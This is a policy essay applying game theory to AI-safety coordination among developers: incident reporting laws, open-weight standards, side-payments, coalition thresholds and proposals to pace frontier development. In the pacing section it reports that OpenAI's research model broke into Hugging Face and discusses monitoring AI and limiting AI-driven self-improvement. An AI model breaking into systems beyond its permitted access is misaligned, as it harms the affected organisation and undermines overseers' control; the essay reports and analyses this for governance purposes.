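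They also argue that mandatory reporting of safety tests could deter developers from neglecting safety to move faster, because outsiders would see it. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on what is reported. A report that a safeguard failed helps other developers avoid the same mistake but does little to help them build a stronger model. A detailed score on a hacking test shows them more clearly how far behind they are. Sending scores only to a government, and warnings about failed safeguards to everyone, would keep much of the benefit while giving rivals less reason to speed up.

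### What developers must report

Current law concentrates on incidents and risk assessments. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes a set amount of training computation. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must also assess the dangers and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

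If a model discovers a weakness in a cipher during a test, the discovery does not necessarily count as an incident under either law. The finding might appear in a risk assessment, but neither law clearly requires the developer to warn the people who rely on the cipher. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to give the federal government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

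The main federal arrangement among the leading companies is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six of them signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Auditors with enough access could confirm a developer's warning without the developer having to publish the method. However, all six signatories are American, so the accord does not cover Z.ai or Moonshot, whose models could make the same discoveries.

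## Rules and agreements suited to each structure

A remedy that suits one structure can be useless or wasteful for another. Every developer should guard its model weights, because one careless developer can expose everyone. But requiring every developer to scan the same software library would mostly duplicate repairs.

| Structure | Example | Remedies that fit | Remedies that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
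| One developer can cause the harm | Publishing a model that writes exploits | Minimum standards for all, help for the least careful, better security, fewer holders of the weights | More caution from developers that are already careful |
| One developer can supply the benefit | Repairing a shared library | A named or paid provider, cost-sharing, more capable developers | A duty on every developer to do the work |
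| Each developer adds a share of the harm | Misuse of hosted products when few users switch | Penalties in proportion to harm, largest providers first | Waiting until every provider agrees |
| Several developers must act | A warning that needs confirmation | A coordinator or independent reviewers | Relying on one volunteer |

Blomquist and colleagues similarly match policies to structures in their study of AI safety as a global public good. For weakest-link problems, they suggest basic safety and monitoring capacity wherever AI is developed or deployed. For best-shot problems, they suggest concentrating money on a few possible breakthroughs and then spreading the results. They also warn that if safety is framed as everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that create most of the risk may feel less responsible for it. This matters most for harms that one developer can cause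 alone, because other developers' restraint can't prevent them.

### Standards that reach every developer

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered rules for open weights, under which a developer could publish a model only with credible evidence that people can manage its risks. Tiers suit the structure of release better than a general ban would, because most open models add nothing dangerous and the first release at a new level of capability causes most of the harm.

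Rules are hard to apply to developers that don't want them. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models calls for safety measures before release, but signing it is voluntary. If each country writes its own tiers, a developer can move to the most lenient country, which Blomquist and colleagues call regulatory flight. A government can pressure foreign developers through things they need, such as chips, hosting or customers. The EU's ban on nudification products, for example, relies on access to the European market. This gives governments less leverage over a company that gives away its model weights.

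Signatures are also a poor measure of an agreement's success. Arce and Sandler describe the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, which committed European countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. On average, countries had already made two thirds of the cut before negotiators drafted the treaty. A promise by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to keep their strongest weights private would likewise change little, since all three already do so and profit from it. To have an effect, an agreement needs signatures from developers that would otherwise publish their weights.

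Poorer countries may see safety standards as a barrier to catching up. Climate negotiators answered a similar complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which asks more of rich countries. Under summation this can work, because one country's larger emissions cut makes up for another's smaller one. Under a weakest-link rule, a lower standard for some developers sets the level of protection for everyone. It would be better to keep one standard and have richer developers or governments pay more of the cost.

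### Helping the least careful developer

Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of having their model weights stolen within a year, and a fifth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one theft is about 14%. Halving the risk at the fifth developer reduces this to 9%, while halving it at all four others reduces it only to 12%. The careful developers may therefore protect the public more by lending security engineers to a competitor than by strengthening their own defences.

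A developer may gain from paying a less secure one to improve its security. Suppose the lower of developers A and B's security levels determines how well both are protected, and each level of protection is worth 12 to each of them. Reaching level *x* costs A *x*² and costs B 3*x*². Without a payment, B stops at level 2, where A nets 20 and B nets 12. At level 3, A would net 27 and B only 9, so both would be better off if A paid B between 3 and 7 to reach it.

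Whether A's help raises B's level depends on its form. If A gave B money, B would keep it and stay at level 2, because its marginal costs and benefits would not change. Free security tools that cut B's cost to 2*x*² would make level 3 B's own best choice. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, show more generally that when players know only their own costs, every player benefits if even one player's costs become likely to be lower. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, compared gifts of income with gifts in kind in the laboratory and found that the results depended on how much the countries differed in size.

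Paying a free driver to hold back is harder, because it doesn't want more protection. In the free-driver game, B nets 1 by publishing, so it would want at least 1 to refrain. Each developer with A's payoffs gets −1 if B publishes, so each would pay up to 1 to prevent it. With one free driver among five developers, the other four could raise 4 and would need only 1. With three free drivers, the other two could raise 2 but would need 3. A payment to one free driver is also wasted if another publishes anyway. This may help explain why side-payments achieved so little in the geoengineering experiment by Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues.

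A government acting for software users could afford to pay a developer more to hold back a model than other developers could. But it would be rewarding companies for building dangerous models, and it would have to keep paying, since a developer that holds back this year can still publish next year. Help with security creates less incentive to make threats than payments do.

### Growing a careful group

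Large groups almost always fail in weakest-link experiments, but Weber found a way to build successful ones. He started with pairs, let them play for several rounds, and then added players, nearly always one at a time, until there were 12. He used the payoffs from van Huyck and colleagues' game, in which players choose an effort from 1 to 7.

In five groups that had 12 members from the start, the lowest effort fell to 1. Nine other groups grew from pairs to 12 members, and newcomers could see the lowest effort from every earlier round. When these groups reached 12, the lowest effort was still 7 in three of them, between 3 and 5 in another three, and 1 in the rest. It soon fell to 1 in one of the middle three. In three more groups, newcomers could not see the earlier results, and the lowest effort was 1 in all three by the time they had eight members. At least six of the ten newcomers in each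 of these three groups chose less than 7 in their first round, so the failures were not due to one careless entrant.

AI developers resemble a growing group in some ways. Two or three have a new capability at first, and others gain it over the following months. Weber's results suggest that the early holders should agree on a standard while there are few of them, and that newcomers should be able to see that everyone has kept to it. A published policy isn't enough to show this, because it contains promises rather than a record of conduct.

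Nobody controls how fast new developers enter, though. In Weber's groups, 24 of the 34 falls in the lowest effort came in a round when the group grew. In a follow-up he reports, one participant in each session decided when to add players, and all four first grew their groups too fast. Two started again more slowly and ended with 12 players at efforts of 6 and 7. AI developers can't start again once weights are published, and a published training method may bring in several newcomers at once. Weber offers no way to raise effort in a large group that has already settled on a low level.

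### Why exclusion fails after a release

Letting players choose their partners worked even better than slow growth. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011), groups of 8 and 24 people played the same kind of game for 30 rounds. In some sessions, two players interacted only if both agreed to, and each player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among that player's partners. Payoffs also rose in proportion to the number of partners. Groups of both sizes soon reached an effort of 7 with everyone included, and players earned 40% to 60% more than in sessions where they couldn't choose partners.

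The players achieved this by excluding those who made little effort, who then raised their effort to get back in. Exclusion was so effective because of the payoffs. Suppose seven players in a group of eight choose 7 and one chooses 1.

| | Each careful player earns | The careless player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone interacts | 10 | 70 |
| The seven exclude the careless player | 111 | 0 |
| The seven exclude the careless player, but its low effort still affects them | 9 | 0 |

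The last row is my adaptation to published weights. In the experiment, exclusion protects the careful players because the excluded players' effort no longer affects them. But when a developer publishes a dangerous model, criminals can use it against people who have never dealt with that developer. Refusing to trade with the developer then protects nobody, and the others lose some business.

Exclusion can still work as a threat. In the free-driver game, B makes a net gain of 1 by publishing, so it would hold back if it expected to lose more than 1 in chips, hosting or customers. But once the weights are out, excluding B would leave the others somewhat worse off without recalling the weights, so B may doubt that they will do it. A penalty written into law is more believable. The threat is also weaker against a developer that export controls already cut off from the best chips, because it has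 less to lose.

### Agreements that wait for enough members

A developer may refuse to promise restraint because it fears being the only one to keep the promise. An agreement can remove this fear by taking effect only when enough developers have joined. If it requires everyone's signature, the result depends on which of the three payoff patterns the developers face.

| | Does everyone sign? | Does everyone comply? |
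|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | Yes, since signing is safe | Yes, if each trusts the others to comply |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes, since 0 is better than −1 | Only if the penalty for publishing alone exceeds 1 |
| Free-driver game | No, since B prefers to publish | The agreement never takes effect |

If an agreement needs every developer's signature, the free driver can veto it. Lowering the threshold lets the agreement start without B, but B then publishes, and A, which has promised not to publish, gets −3 instead of −1. Under a pure weakest-link rule, a partial coalition gains nothing, and its members may be worse off than if they had never signed. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* gives an example from finance, where measures against money laundering and tax evasion fail as long as some countries offer tax havens. A vote among developers would correct some honest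 misjudgements but would not change these incentives.

Partial coalitions are also fragile. Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer found in *Conditional cooperation in two public goods games* that players in a weakest-link game match the lowest contribution among the others, whereas when contributions are added together, they match the others' contributions more generally. Members of a coalition may likewise show only as much restraint as the least careful outsider.

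An agreement has better prospects when developers reach a capability at different times. Suppose six developers could publish equivalent models in months 0, 1, 2, 8, 10 and 14, and each publishes as soon as it can unless it has signed the agreement.

| Who signs | First release |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 0 |
| The fastest developer | Month 1 |
| The three fastest | Month 8 |
| The five fastest | Month 14 |
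| The five slowest | Month 0 |

An agreement to withhold a dangerous capability delays it by eight months if the three leading developers sign, but even five signatories achieve no delay without the leader. The delay effectively lasts until the fastest developer outside the agreement catches up. The agreement should therefore take effect once the leaders have joined, without waiting for a fixed share of all developers. Members could use the delay to repair software, for example by giving selected defenders early access.

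### Naming and paying a volunteer

For benefits that one developer can supply, the main task is to settle which developer will supply them. Arce and Sandler suggest that an outside body can signal to each participant what its part is. Their example is peacekeeping, where the location of a crisis can determine which countries respond. A similar body could assign each software library to one developer, perhaps the one that uses it most.

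Such an assignment is largely self-enforcing. In the library game with five developers, a repair costs 1 and is worth 3 to each developer. The chosen developer knows that the others will wait, so it nets 2 by scanning and nothing by refusing. If the duty rotates, each developer scans one time in five and nets 2.8 on average. If each developer decides alone, they average 2 in the symmetric equilibrium, and a quarter of the libraries go unrepaired.

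A better-shot good does not need everyone to contribute. In one of Arce and Sandler's better-shot games with three players, the total payoff is 22 if two contribute fully and the third contributes nothing, but 21 if all three contribute fully. A small group of willing developers can therefore supply such a good without waiting for the rest, but it cannot secure restraint.

If a repair mainly benefits outsiders such as hospitals, even a developer assigned to make it may refuse to do so unpaid. A government could hire one developer to make the repairs, or charge all developers a fee to fund them. The contract should pay for repairs that users have installed, since a list of flaws alone leaves most of the work to the maintainers.

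### How many developers should have the capability?

Reducing the number of capable developers lowers the risk that one of them causes a disaster, but it also removes potential volunteers and defenders. Governments influence the number through export controls, licences, subsidies and merger decisions.

Supporters of keeping a dangerous capability to a few developers can point out that restraint has to hold at every developer, every time it reconsiders. Fewer holders also means fewer targets for thieves. Two or three developers can watch one another and negotiate, and in laboratory experiments pairs usually coordinate while groups of six almost never do. If a single release could kill many people and nobody can recall it, no number of volunteers makes up for one more developer that might publish.

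The first argument for having more developers is that a few developers could make mistakes too. A sole developer could misjudge a danger with no competitor able to test its claims, or keep quiet about a weakness that others would have reported. It would hold power over governments as well as customers, and could decide which hospitals and governments get defensive tools and at what price. Under a monopoly, Hugging Face could not have turned to GLM-5.2 when American models refused its requests.

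Suppose each developer has an independent 30% chance of making an important repair, and either a 5% or a 1% chance of a harmful release. The table shows how the number of developers that minimises the expected loss changes with the stakes.

| Harm from a release, compared with a missed repair | Best number, 5% release risk each | Best number, 1% release risk each |
|---|---|---|
| One third as large | 10 | 13 |
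| Equal | 6 | 10 |
| Three times as large | 3 | 7 |
| Ten times as large | 0 | 4 |

These figures leave out free-riding, which would reduce the value of extra volunteers, and the dangers of concentrated power, which would raise the best number of developers. They still show that making each developer safer can partly substitute for having fewer of them. If a harmful release does three times as much damage as a missed repair, cutting each developer's release risk from 5% to 1% raises the best number from three to seven.

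A new developer can also change how the others behave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer because rivals copy its practices to compete for staff and customers. He calls this a race to the top, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of a harmful release, for a joint risk of 41%, and a sixth joins with a 2% chance. If its example lowers the others' chances to 8%, the joint risk falls to 35%. If the added competition raises them to 12%, the joint risk rises to 48%.

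Part of the conflict disappears once we distinguish between holding a model's weights and using the model. A few developers can hold the weights while thousands of defenders use the model through hosted access, so the number of volunteers can grow without adding anyone who could publish the weights. The few holders would remain just as powerful, but rules on fair access for defenders and a right to appeal refusals would partly address this.

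### Proposals to pace the frontier

Several developers now propose to limit the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave as reasons that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's research model had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Some forms of coordination among companies would need government support because of legal obstacles.

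In November he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The voluntary White House accord goes less far. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

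Pacing needs a limit that means the same thing at every company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one in November, based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers would promise not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

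One problem with capping loss is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A cap on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and the developer that took it furthest would then determine how fast capabilities advance.

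Companies also measure loss differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more fragments per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per fragment. If two models predict a passage equally well but one divides it into 30% more fragments, its loss per fragment is 23% lower. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion but would not prevent deliberate manipulation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably look weak on ordinary text. They think a limit on loss would do some good, but less than other pacing proposals, and would work best as one measure among several.

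Anyone relying on a limit also needs to know whether the others are keeping to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early trial of outside verification. METR, which evaluates AI models, had extensive access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Competitors therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. Letting evaluators show the full evidence to a government, as bank supervisors do, would ease this problem.

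Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was meanwhile developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on pacing. A player in an assurance game would behave this way, but a company that never meant to slow down could make the same statement.

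Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning. A limit that stopped everyone near the current frontier could preserve Anthropic's lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, which suggests that some rivals also see an advantage in slowing together, though they risk little by agreeing in public.

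Even if all the leading American companies complied, the size of their lead would limit how long they could delay dangerous capabilities. Suppose they are six months ahead of the fastest outsider, and the outsider keeps its pace. If they stop, the outsider catches up after six months. If they halve their speed, it catches up after 12 months, at a capability they would otherwise have reached after six. Either way, they delay dangerous capabilities by at most six months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. For that, outsiders would have to slow down too, whether because they depend on the leaders' discoveries, export controls deny them chips, or China joins the agreement. So far, the American and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
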